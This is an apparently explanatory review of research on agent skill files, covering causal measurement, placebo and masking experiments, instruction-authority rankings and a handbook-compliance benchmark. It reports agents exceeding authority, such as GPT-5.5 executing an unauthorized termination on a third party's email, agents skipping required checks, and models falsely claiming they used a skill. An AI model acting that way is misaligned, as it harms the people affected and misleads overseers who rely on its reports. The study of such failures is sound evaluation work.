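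The paper calls its measure the Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect, or RAE. If b is the number of rescued tasks, c the number of spoiled tasks and n the number of tasks with retrieval, then

RAE = (b − c) / n

In the example, this is (3 − 7)/40, or −10 points. The effect over the whole benchmark is a weighted average of the two groups' effects. Here it is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 2.5, or −3.75 points, which matches the fall from 60 solved tasks to 57.

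The misleading 17.5 points can also be broken down:

apparent gain = difference in difficulty + RAE − change on the other tasks

Without skills, the two groups score 90% and 60%, so the difference in difficulty is 30 points. Subtracting 10 for the harm on tasks where the agent retrieved skills and 2.5 for the improvement on the others leaves an apparent gain of 17.5 points. The apparent gain can therefore be positive even when every retrieved skill does harm, if the agent retrieves skills mainly for tasks it finds easy.

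The researchers applied this measure to 17 models on short Python problems and, separately, on mathematics problems. The programming library contained nine skills on standard techniques such as binary search. Each search automatically loaded the full text of the three best matches into the agent's context. Four models never retrieved a skill on the programming tasks. The other 13 each attempted four sets of problems, giving 52 results.

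The RAE was negative in 34 of these 52 results, positive in 12 and zero in 6. In 17 results, the apparent gain and the RAE had opposite signs. In 10 of those, the apparent gain made skills look helpful when they hurt, and in the other 7 it made them look harmful when they helped, so it isn't biased in one direction.

The same library can help one model and harm another, and some of the effects are large. On one set of 78 Python problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 with retrieval failed 19 that it had solved without it, and solved one that it had failed. If these differences were due to chance, with each changed task equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 25,000 experiments. On a different set, with 71 problems, retrieval helped Qwen3-235B solve 13 that it had failed and made it fail 2 that it had solved. The effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to zero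 throughout.

The programming results are weak evidence about skills for specialist work. Most models can write a binary search without instructions, so the library couldn't help them much, and the problems required one short answer rather than a long session with tools. The RAE also isn't a fair way to rank models, because each model chooses its own set of retrieved tasks.

Pairing removes differences between tasks, but it doesn't make retrieval random. In a long session, an agent might open a skill because its work is already going badly. Comparing those runs with ordinary ones would then make the skill look harmful. This matters less for short problems, where the agent has usually done little work before it searches. Sorting pairs by how well the agent followed the skill, as Han and colleagues did, is more prone to the same kind of bias.

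### Replacing the text with a placebo

An agent given a skill gets the skill's advice, but also a longer prompt, a tool for finding skills and an extra step before the work. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers can give a comparison agent the same tool, the same format and perhaps the same length of text, but replace the advice. Medical researchers do something similar when they give a comparison group a pill without the active ingredient.

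*Skill Following* does this with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two of the models that skills appeared to harm. In one version, the search tool returned nothing. In the others, it returned uninformative filler, real skills on irrelevant subjects, or deliberately misleading skills. The table gives the change in points compared with runs that had no search tool.

| What the search tool returned | DeepSeek, tasks with retrieval | DeepSeek, all tasks | Gemini, tasks with retrieval | Gemini, all tasks |
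|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Nothing | – | −10.0 | – | −15.4 |
| Filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Misleading skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

The paper concludes that badly written skills can't be the only cause of the harm, since the RAE stays negative whatever the tool returns. The control with an empty tool supports the stronger conclusion that much of the apparent harm from skills occurred even when the agent received no skill text. The RAE is undefined there because no task had a retrieved skill, but the score over all tasks still fell by 10.0 and 15.4 points. Having the tool, or trying to use it, seems to have been enough to lower the score.

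The other rows are harder to compare with one another because the normal skills ran on three different sets of 80 problems, whereas each control ran three times on the same set. On shared tasks, DeepSeek did 4.1 points better with the normal skills than with filler in two comparisons and equally well in the third, although the table makes the filler look less harmful. Gemini did worse with the normal skills in all three comparisons, but only one difference was clearly larger than chance. The controls show that the normal text didn't repair the damage, but they don't establish which kind of text does the most damage.

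Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, controlled the length more tightly and put the skill directly into the prompt, which avoided the complication of a search tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the four skills, which were left unedited, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks with the full skill, with no skill, and with versions that lacked the worked examples, the reference notes or both. For the placebo, Huang wrote guides to setting up office supplies, each in the same format as the skill it replaced and within 1% of its length.

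| Text before the task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Steps only | 67.5% |
| Steps and worked examples | 68.5% |
| Steps and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Office-supply guide | 66.9% |

The full skill beat the office-supply guide by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4. Removing parts of the skill made almost no difference either. At most, these averages show that the advice in the four skills had no large effect, good or bad, on the share of tasks passed.

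A placebo can also cast doubt on a plausible explanation. The pass rate for data cleaning was 57.1% with no skill, 50.8% with the full skill, and 52.4% with the office-supply guide, which contains no rules about data. Huang suggests that general rules in the skill sometimes conflicted with the specific task, and found examples. Those conflicts may have caused some failures, but because the rate also fell with the office-supply guide, there is little reason to think they caused most of the drop.

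The experiment had limited room to detect a benefit. Without a skill, the models already passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and failed 11 more than 70% of the time, leaving only 17 of intermediate difficulty. Huang also didn't test a skill written by an expert. Because such a skill ought to work, it would have served as a positive control, showing whether the test could detect a good skill.

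Neither of these placebo experiments used skills known to produce a large benefit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the SkillsBench gain might come from having more context, and call for controls with random or irrelevant text of the same length. Extra length is unlikely to explain a task going from 0 to 44 passes out of 54, but it could explain a few points of an average gain. A placebo could also show how much of a gain depends on the order of the steps and how much on a single useful fact.

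### Removing skills at random

A skill library may help on average even if some of its skills do nothing or cause harm. Removing one skill at a time can help identify them, but a skill's effect can depend on which others are present. If two skills both tell the agent to back up the database, removing just one changes nothing.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, handle this by drawing random subsets of the library, called masks. Each skill has a 40% chance of being in each mask. The agent then attempts a set of development tasks once under every mask. For skill j and task i, the estimated effect is

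C(j, i) = (success rate on i under masks that include j) − (success rate on i under masks that leave j out)

The skills in each mask are chosen at random, so the agent's preferences can't distort the comparison. Masks that include a given skill aren't systematically paired with easier tasks, more helpful other skills or luckier runs. This is the main advantage over the RAE, where the agent decides when to retrieve a skill.

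Random masking estimates a skill's average effect across different combinations of the other skills. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time when neither of two backup skills is available and 80% of the time when it has one or both. If 60% of masks leave out the second skill, the first adds 30 points in those masks and nothing in the rest, so its average effect is 18 points. Deleting the first skill from the complete library would have no effect, because the second would still be there. Someone deciding whether to remove one skill from an existing library needs to know the effect of that deletion, not the average that random masking estimates.

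The experiment was small, so its estimates are noisy despite the randomization. Wang and colleagues used 12 masks and 15 development tasks, or 180 runs per model. Each skill appears in about five masks. If the agent solves a task under four of those five masks and under three of the other seven, the estimated effect is 0.80 − 0.43, or 0.37. The standard deviation of such an estimate can be as high as 0.29, so a skill with no effect could easily produce an estimate that large.

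This matters for the paper's central claim that many skills help on some tasks and harm others, so that their effects cancel out in an overall average. Wang and colleagues measure this variation as the difference between a skill's highest and lowest estimated effects across the 15 tasks. Noise inflates that difference because it uses only the most extreme estimates. If all 15 estimates had the maximum noise, the difference would average about 1.0 for a skill that did nothing. The noise is smaller on tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, but a large difference is still poor evidence that a skill's effect varies between tasks.

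The paper's main example is a rule about checking playback on Spotify, which distracted an agent that was shopping for a coffee grinder. The rule's average effect across the 15 development tasks was −0.067. If the errors on those tasks are independent, the standard deviation of that average could be as high as 0.075. The rule may well be harmful, but this estimate alone isn't enough to establish that.

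A better test is whether the estimates improve performance on new tasks. For each new task, a method called ASSAY averages each skill's estimates over the eight most similar development tasks and hides the skills with a negative predicted effect. On the harder set of tasks in AppWorld, which simulates nine consumer apps, GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% without skills, 49.9% with a library built by an earlier method, and 66.4% with ASSAY. DeepSeek-V3 completed 47.0%, 63.1% and 69.3% in the same three conditions.

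These gains suggest that the estimates contain useful information, but masking isn't the only difference between the methods. ASSAY also rewrites some skills and includes five hand-written templates that the masking never removes. Based on a separate ablation, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to hiding skills task by task. Unlike those in a typical skill store, the library's skills are mostly short rules produced by the agent's earlier attempts, and the harness puts them all into the system prompt, so the agent doesn't choose which to load. The same method would work with SKILL.md files, but it would then measure the effect of installing a skill, including runs in which the agent never reads it.

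### What a pass or a fail cannot show

An experiment that measures only results, even a perfectly randomized one, wouldn't show whether the agent followed the text. If the result doesn't change, the agent may still have followed the skill, because precautions such as making a backup affect the result only when something goes wrong.

The average can also stay nearly the same when individual results change in both directions. In Huang's experiment, the full skill lowered the pass rate by only 0.8 points, but it turned 19 failures into passes and 23 passes into failures. One data-cleaning task required replacing missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" in capitals. With the notes included, the output followed them and failed.

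A changed result doesn't show that the agent followed the skill. An agent could copy the address of the flood thresholds from a skill, ignore the rest of the procedure and pass a task it would otherwise have failed. The empty search tool lowered scores even though it gave the agent no text to follow.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they asked agents to write their own skills, then gave those skills to fresh agents attempting the tasks. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. But in 10 of 12 trajectories they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned the generated skills, so bad advice in the skills can't have caused those runs to fail. The researchers had picked trajectories with extreme differences between conditions, so 10 in 12 isn't an estimate of how often this happens.

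In another of these tasks, calculating the mass of a scanned object, the agent did use the skill. The generated file wrongly stated that the measurements were in millimeters, and the agent ran the skill's script without questioning the conversion. Its answer was off by a factor of 1,000, so it failed. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimeter interpretation too, so the same behavior would now count as a success.

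## When a skill helps or harms, is it for the reason its text gives?

Suppose paired runs show that agents complete more migrations with the migration skill than without it. The gain could come from the dry run, which is meant to catch mistakes before they reach the live database. It could also come from the backup script, which may contain the address of the right server when the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong, or from a page of precautions that makes the agent check its commands twice. A person who has read the file will probably credit the dry run. If the address explains the gain, though, the agent may have been skipping the dry run, and the gain will disappear when someone moves the server.

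### Four ways a skill can help

Each way of helping should leave a different trace in the trajectories.

| How the skill helps | Example | What the trajectories would show |
|---|---|---|
| It supplies a missing fact | The address of the backup server | Without the skill, the agent searches or guesses. With it, the agent uses a value that appears in the file. |
| It gives an order of work | Dry run before the live change | The agent takes steps in the file's order that it otherwise omits or takes in another order. |
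| It keeps the agent on a path it already knew | The usual commands for a migration | Some runs without the skill take the same path. Runs with it take that path more often and with fewer detours. |
| It prompts more care | Any list of precautions | The agent adds checks, including some that the file never mentions. |

A single pair of runs is often not enough to tell these explanations apart. If the agent skips the dry run when it doesn't have the skill, it may not have known to do one, or it may usually do one and have skipped it this time. Researchers need several runs without the skill to find out which. To isolate the effect of added care, they also need a comparison text that urges caution without giving the procedure, a variation on the placebo skills described earlier.

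The answer also depends on the model, since the same line may give one model new information and only repeat what another has already learned. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, reports how much models gained when each answered once with a skill in its prompt. On tasks about generative AI, the small model Gemma 4 E4B gained 14.2 points and GPT-5.4 gained 3.1.

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* searches for such traces automatically. Its rules flag a run when, for example, the agent takes a step from the skill that it omitted without the skill, or adds a safeguard for a special case that the skill lists. Other rules look for repeated work, text copied from the skill where it doesn't fit, and files that nobody requested. Across 49 software tasks, skills raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average pass rate by only 0.3 points, but the rules found 522 patterns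 of influence. The model already passed at least 90% of the tests without a skill on 37 of the tasks, so the pass rate had little room to rise. The paper calls this comparison of single runs descriptive rather than causal. Two runs without the skill would also differ from each other, so some of the 522 patterns may be ordinary variation.

### Skills compared with stored workflows

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tried to measure how often each mechanism operates. They ran agents on tasks from SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the related Terminal-Bench-Pro, and kept the tasks on which the agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They then used five attempts at each task to help later runs of the same task. Some runs received a stored workflow, which is a cleaned-up record of the earlier attempts. Others received a SKILL.md file that a model had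 distilled from that record. "Raw" runs received neither. They also varied how many of the five source attempts had succeeded, from all to none.

To study mechanisms, they matched one run of each kind on the same task, giving 528 groups of three. Agents succeeded in 59.1% of the raw runs, 55.9% of those with a stored workflow and 61.9% of those with a skill. The success rate with skills was 6.1 points higher than with workflows (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4). It was 2.8 points higher than in raw runs (95% interval −2.3 to 8.0), so these runs don't establish that skills helped on average. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 528 groups cover only 88 tasks, each repeated for six mixtures of source attempts.

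The effect of a skill depended heavily on its content, which the average does not show. In the full experiment, skills made from five successful attempts raised the success rate by 11 to 29 points, while skills made from five failed attempts lowered it. Both results held on all three benchmarks and for both agents, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The files had the same format, so the pattern can't be explained by agents merely becoming more careful whenever they see a skill. This is good evidence that the content matters, though a skill distilled from successful attempts at the same task has an advantage that most installed skills lack.

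On 26 of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, the researchers also gave Gemini shorter texts. A plan of three to five steps, based only on the task instructions, produced a success rate of 47.7%, close to the 50.0% for raw runs. A template based on the earlier attempts, which stressed success conditions and checks, raised the rate to 59.2%. The stored workflow reached 62.3% and the skill 79.2%. A list of steps alone therefore seems to have contributed little, while encouragement to check may account for part of the skill's benefit. But the template also drew on experience with the tasks, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

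### What the mechanism labels mean

For each group of three runs, a language model compared the trajectories and chose one of five labels for how the skill had acted:

- Procedural anchor: the skill gave "a usable procedure, ordering, checklist, tool sequence, or verification plan."
- Knowledge injection: it supplied concrete knowledge that the agent lacked.
- Failure warning: it described a pitfall that the agent then avoided.
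- None: the agent made no meaningful use of it.
- Counterproductive: it misled the agent or made the run worse.

The judge chose procedural anchoring in 65.7% of cases and knowledge injection in 4.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that skills mostly stabilize the agent's actions rather than supply missing facts. But the definition of procedural anchoring covers three of the four ways of helping in the table above: keeping the agent to a procedure it already knew, giving it a new one, and reminding it to check. The 65.7% therefore doesn't measure how often a skill did the first of these.

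The low share for knowledge partly follows from how the researchers made the skills. They kept only tasks that the agent could sometimes solve unaided, so it rarely lacked an essential fact. The skills came from the agent's own attempts, and the instructions for writing them were to leave out task-specific file paths and data. A skill from an outside expert can contain much that the agent doesn't know, such as where to find the flood thresholds in the SkillsBench task about rivers.

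One published example shows how hard the categories are to apply. The agent had to speed up a shopping website whose checkout needed a user record, a configuration and a profile. The program could request the profile only after it had the user record. With a stored workflow, the agent's code waited for both the record and the configuration before requesting the profile. The checkout took 915 milliseconds and failed a test with a limit of 800 milliseconds. The skill advised starting a dependent request as soon as its prerequisite arrives. With the skill, the agent wrote code that did this, and the checkout passed at about 710 milliseconds.

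The skill plausibly helped for the reason its text gives, since the code matches the advice. It is harder to tell whether the agent learned the technique from the skill or was reminded of it. The skill came from one successful attempt and four failed ones, so the agent had solved the task at least once without it. That suggests a reminder, but the trajectory would fit either explanation.

The judge also labeled each run with the main reason it ended as it did. The table shows some of the reasons for failure, as percentages of all runs of each kind.

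| Main reason for failure | Raw | Stored workflow | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty setup or environment | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Error in the algorithm | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Checking without running the program | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Skill guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Setup problems nearly vanish with a skill, which makes sense because working setup commands are easy to write down and repeat, but errors in the algorithm barely change. Long workflow records seem to use up the agent's time.

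The 10.0% figure for misapplied or ignored guidance leaves out nearly all runs in which an agent ignored the skill and succeeded, because each run gets only one label and successful runs nearly always get a label for success. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents depart from skills. Among failed runs with a skill, about a quarter were labeled as misapplied or ignored guidance. Some of the apparent improvement elsewhere in the table may also come from relabeling. If an agent makes the same algorithmic error with and without a skill, the judge can label it an algorithmic error in the run without the skill and misapplied guidance in the run with it.

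### Can labels assigned afterwards establish causes?

The judge had access to each run's outcome and whether it had a skill, and it credited the skill in almost every successful skill run. It labeled 61.6% of the skill runs "skill-guided success", and 61.9% of them succeeded. Yet only 40.9% of the runs without a skill failed, so even if skills had rescued every one of those tasks, at least a third of the successes credited to a skill would have been on tasks where the agent also succeeded without one. The judge also called 10.4% of the runs without a skill skill-guided.

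A human annotator confirmed that the original descriptions of behavior matched the trajectories, and agreed with the model on 95.8% of decisions about how to group them. This supports the choice of categories, but the check didn't cover all the labels on the 528 groups. The judge received only the first 4,000 and last 8,000 characters of each trajectory, so it could have missed a dry run in the middle of a long session.

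Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, tested more directly whether observers can identify a skill's influence. Twelve models answered 300 logic problems with and without a skill for reasoning from given rules, and the researchers counted the skill as influential when the final answer changed. For problem i, let rᵢ be 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise, and let aᵢ be 1 if the model afterwards said it had used the skill. The rate at which the claim and the measured influence disagree is

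Γ = (number of problems where aᵢ ≠ rᵢ) / (number of problems)

The answer changed in about 34% of the 3,600 pairs. In 95% of the pairs, the models wrote that they had used the skill. A separate language model, used as a judge, flagged 76% of the runs as depending on the skill, but the answer had changed in only 31% of those, about the same share as picking runs at random would give.

This standard is strict, because a skill can shape the reasoning without changing the answer. The judge in *Demystifying Agent Skills* could compare runs with and without the skill. But an observer who sees only one trajectory has little basis for saying that the skill changed the result, even if the trajectory resembles what the skill describes.

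Hu and colleagues also changed parts of the skill, which is a better way to find out what matters. GPT-5.4-mini solved 29% of the problems without a skill. The correct skill raised its score by 52 points, and the same procedure under another skill's name raised it by 50. A different procedure under the original name lowered it by 1 point. So the gain came from the procedure's text, at least for the models that gained substantially. This doesn't show that the text taught the model to reason, because 29% is below what guessing should achieve on problems with two equally common answers. The skill may partly have helped the model give a usable answer.

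*AECG* (2026), which describes a system for managing what agents learn from experience, uses a more cautious procedure for assigning blame. Two judges must each connect a specific clause of the skill to a specific action in the failure. They must also consider whether the agent disobeyed the skill, a tool broke, or the trouble began before the agent applied the skill. The system records blame only if the judges agree. This should remove some careless labels, but it can't replace running the task without the skill, since both judges may share a mistaken explanation.

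### How skills can cause failures

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines failures caused by skills. The researchers took tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, a collection of software-engineering tasks, and added public skills with descriptions similar to those of the original skills. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the tasks in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The candidate cases were those where the agent failed a task with one skill but passed it with a different skill or none. The researchers then read the trajectories, removed ambiguous and duplicate cases, and agreed on a cause for each of the rest.

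They started with 315 candidates and kept 125.

| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent implemented a required element incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked in an environment that didn't match the test's | 13 |
| The procedure used up the time or budget | 4 |
| The skill didn't apply to the task | 2 |

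Only two failures came from a skill that plainly didn't apply. Most of the harmful skills were on the right topic but led the agent to get a detail wrong. A reader would have expected these skills to help, so the harm is hard to foresee from the description alone.

In one case, the agent had to build a demonstration program that answers questions using passages retrieved from documents. Users had to be able to configure the size of the text chunks, their overlap, the number of passages retrieved and the language model's parameters. The agent loaded a skill with an example that showed the three retrieval settings but no model settings. It followed the example and wrote command-line options for the question, the chunk size, the overlap and the number of passages. A test for configurable model parameters then failed. In the comparison run, the agent had included a setting for the model's name.

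Every setting that the agent took from the skill was correct. The agent failed because it treated the skill's example as a complete list and left out an item that the task named. A reader of the skill could have predicted the settings that the agent wrote, but would have needed to compare the example with the task to notice the missing item.

Comparing one run with the skill to one without it can't prove that the skill caused the omission, because agents also forget requirements without skills. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time with or without the skill, it will fail with the skill and pass without it in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of pairs. Reading the trajectories helps rule out such accidents, but reviewers who know that the run with the skill failed may be too quick to connect the failure to the skill. Repeating both runs several times would be more convincing.

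The word "harmful" is also a problem because only 38 of the 125 failures rest on a comparison with no skill. The other 87 rest on a comparison with a different skill. When both kinds of comparison revealed the same failure, Dong and colleagues kept the one with no skill, so the agent may also have failed without any skill in many of the 87 cases. Those cases show that a better skill was possible, but they don't show that the agent would have done better with none.

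The researchers also found 182 cases in which the agent passed but the skill increased both time and token use, and more than doubled at least one of them. In 67 of these cases, the main cause was excessive testing, debugging or checking. An instruction to take more care can therefore prevent a failure in one task and waste time in another, even if the agent follows it in both.

### Departing from good text and obeying bad text

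Suppose two migrations go wrong. In one, the agent skips the dry run and applies a faulty change. In the other, it carries out all six steps, but scripts/backup.sh copies a database that the company no longer uses, so there is nothing to restore when the change fails. Editing the script would fix only the second problem, because the first agent had good instructions and didn't follow them.

The label "misapplied or ignored" in *Demystifying Agent Skills* covers both agents that misapply a skill and agents that ignore it. *Skill Coverage* (2026) points out a similar ambiguity in failed checks, which may mean that the skill's guidance was poor or that the agent neglected good guidance. Its method for strengthening skills suggests a way to tell these apart. In one example, a skill for PDF files already explained how to read a document's metadata, but the agent didn't follow it. The researchers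 made the instruction more prominent, without adding new advice, and ran the task again. If agents succeed reliably after such a change, they probably failed before because they neglected sound advice.

It is easiest to see models following bad text when researchers plant the error. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their logic skill that allowed models to apply a rule backwards, which leads to a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini solved every problem without a skill, but its accuracy fell by 19 points with the misleading skill. GPT-5.4-mini gained 50 points from the same misleading skill, almost as much as from the correct one. It may have used the correct parts and ignored the bad rule, though the scores don't show whether it detected the error.

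An agent can be right to ignore a skill. In *SkillAny* (2026), agents working on the software platform GitLab typically ignored skills for browsing projects when their task was to create a repository or invite a member. An agent can also correct a skill's text. In the simulated household in *SkillMaster* (2026), the instructions in one skill were to put an object inside the microwave before heating it, but heating worked only while the agent held the object. The agent rewrote the instruction after completing such a task. On a test task where it had previously spent eight confused steps at the microwave, it then heated the object in two steps.

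When an agent departs from a skill's text, it may be making an error or a sensible repair. Suppose the skill says "Back up the database with scripts/backup.sh", but the agent uses the database's built-in snapshot command instead. This may save the migration if the script is broken, but it may make the backup useless if the script also copies encryption keys that the snapshot leaves out. A reader can't tell from the instruction which is true, or whether its author cared about the script or only about having a backup.

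Some skills partly settle this by giving reasons or naming acceptable alternatives. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), which analyzed the contents of 180 skills, found that some give a fallback for when a step fails. An agent that takes the fallback leaves the main sequence but is still following the skill. But a skill's author can't list every situation, and the reader must still know whether the step failed.

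This makes the compliance scores discussed earlier harder to interpret. Under a strict checklist, the useful snapshot counts as a missed requirement, and running the obsolete script earns full credit. The task's result isn't enough to judge by either, because agents sometimes reach a right answer without running the prescribed procedure at all. To judge a departure from the skill's text, a reviewer needs to know what the step was for, what the agent knew at the time, and whether what it did instead served the same purpose. The agent's own explanation may help, but the reviewer needs to check it against the recorded actions, because the models in the logic experiment readily claimed to have used a skill that hadn't changed their answer.

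## What happens when a skill conflicts with the user, the system prompt or the model's training?

An agent that opens the migration skill also has other instructions, which may conflict with it. The user may have written, "Add the column now and skip the backup. It's only test data." The company that deployed the agent may have used the system prompt to forbid changes to live databases during office hours. The model also has trained dispositions, which are habits and preferences it follows without being told to, such as using the database's built-in snapshot command instead of an unfamiliar script. To predict what the agent will do, a reader of the skill needs to know which of these it will put first.

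### The ranking that developers intend

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It gives each instruction a level of authority that depends on its source.

| Level | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages |
| Developer | The company or programmer building on the model |
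| User | The person making the request |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text |

OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. A higher level overrides a lower one, and within a level a later message overrides an earlier one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to tutor a student in algebra by giving only hints. If the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. The system prompt that a company writes for its own agent counts as a developer instruction, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself.

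OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec. They list changes such as guidance about teenagers and false premises, but no change to the ranking.

Anthropic's order of trust is looser. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators (the companies and individuals who build on Claude), then users. Anthropic calls these three Claude's principals. The order is "not a strict hierarchy", because users have some entitlements that operators can't remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. Claude should treat instructions in "conversational inputs", such as tool results, documents and search results, as information, not commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take them into account but act on its principals' guidance.

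Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the rankings are evidence of what the developers intend but only weak evidence of what an agent will do.

### Where skill text stands

Neither OpenAI's levels nor Anthropic's lists of principals and inputs mention skill files, so the standing of these files is unsettled. The harness rules described earlier determine which copy of a skill loads and how much of it survives compaction, but not how much authority the text has once it is in the model's context.

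In Codex, the model opens SKILL.md like any other file, so the text arrives as tool output. OpenAI's ranking gives tool output no authority by default, so the model should ignore the skill's instructions "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it". This exception probably covers most skills. A user who types a skill's name is asking the agent to follow it, and so is a company whose system prompt tells the agent to use the installed skills. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks the model to follow the procedures on a company wiki page, and OpenAI treats the page as having delegated authority.

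Claude Code inserts a skill's text into the conversation. Anthropic notes that operators usually write in the system prompt but can also inject text into the conversation, so a skill might count as an operator's instruction. It might equally count as a document, which Claude should weigh only as information. The text's status can also change as it moves between agents. The six migration steps come from a principal if one agent copies them into its orders to a subagent, but they are a conversational input if the subagent reads the file and reports them back.

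Even when somebody has clearly delegated authority to a skill, its level of authority may be uncertain. For example, the user who wants to skip the backup sends her message before the agent opens the skill, whose first step is a backup. If the skill has no authority, the agent should follow her request. If it has user-level authority, a literal reading of OpenAI's rule about later messages would restore the backup, because the agent read the skill after her message. That reading would be unreasonable, since OpenAI also wants models to consider the intent behind instructions, and hers is clear. If the skill has the developer's authority, the backup goes ahead regardless of the order. A reader can't tell from the skill file which of these cases applies.

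A skill is best understood as having the authority of whoever installed it or asked for it. Publishing a skill gives its author no authority over the agents that use it. Anthropic lets operators raise users' permissions only as high as the operators' own, and by the same logic a skill that a user installs shouldn't override the operator's system prompt.

Anthropic's more specific guidelines, which may cover how Claude works with tools, could settle some of these conflicts. But in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar finds it unclear what sources those guidelines draw on and how they rank against one another.

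### A skill against the user's request

Agents sometimes follow a skill when they should follow the user. In Huang's data-cleaning task, the agent's output used the skill's wording for missing values instead of the wording the user requested. But most of the evidence about conflicting requests concerns agents that abandon a written policy too easily.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a long policy document. The researchers work at Surge AI, which builds tests and training environments for models. Their 65 tasks are set in ten fictional companies and cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task gives the agent a folder of files, an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages and, nearly always, email and chat. The user makes an ordinary request, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook.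 Every task has its own version of the handbook, with altered names, thresholds and deadlines, so a model can't succeed by remembering a version it has seen before.

Programs grade the final state of the files and services against 824 criteria, about 13 per task, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Of the 824, 592 check that the agent did something required and 232 check that it did nothing forbidden or outside the task. In one task, the agent must add three exit interviews to a calendar of 283 events, and it fails if the final count isn't exactly 286.

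The researchers ran 30 configurations of 20 models, four times per task. The table gives the best result for ten of the models.

| Model | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.9% |

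More reasoning made little difference. Raising the effort setting improved Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points. Each configuration has only 260 runs, so chance could explain changes of this size.

Many failed runs came close to passing. If the graders had forgiven one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort would have passed about 46% of runs and GPT-5.5 about 32%. For comparison, a model that met each of 13 criteria independently with a probability of 0.89 would pass about 22% of runs under the strict rule and about 57% with one miss forgiven. Both models fall short of 57%, GPT-5.5 by a long way, so their misses tend to come in groups. Differences in difficulty between tasks explain some of this, and one bad decision can also break several criteria at once.

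### Four ways of losing hold of a handbook

Panavas and colleagues read failed trajectories and found that most fit one of four patterns. They don't give a count for each, so the cases below illustrate the patterns but don't show how common each one is.

**A request overrides the standing policy.** In a human-resources task, the handbook allowed an involuntary termination only with written authorization from the HR director or the employee relations specialist. The vice president of administration, who was neither, emailed an order to terminate an employee immediately. The agent should have held the request and escalated it. Surge AI examined three trials and reports that GPT-5.5 carried out the termination in all of them. The agent filed the ticket, requested the final pay, told IT to revoke the employee's access, and announced the departure in Slack. In one trial, it searched for the written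 authorization, found none, and proceeded anyway.

The user had told the agent to follow the handbook, so the conflict was between a policy the user had endorsed and an email from a third party, not between a skill and the user. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would treat the email as a command, but the agent put it first, although it was the lowest-ranked source. The user may have contributed by also telling the agent to complete any action due "within X days" right away.

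**The agent runs a check and ignores the result.** A finance handbook required a manager's approval for any suspense item (a transaction awaiting classification) above $5,000. The approval message for one $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item, found the message and looked up five Slack users' profiles to identify who had posted it. It briefly suspected the analyst, then mistook his account for the finance controller's and cleared the item. Surge AI also uses this run to illustrate how an agent loses track of details over a long session. The categories overlap, so they work better as descriptions than as explanations.

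**The agent skips the check.** A specialty pharmacy's handbook forbade the agent to submit a request to the insurer without lab results from the past six months. The result on file was one day too old, and its date was in the filename. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file.

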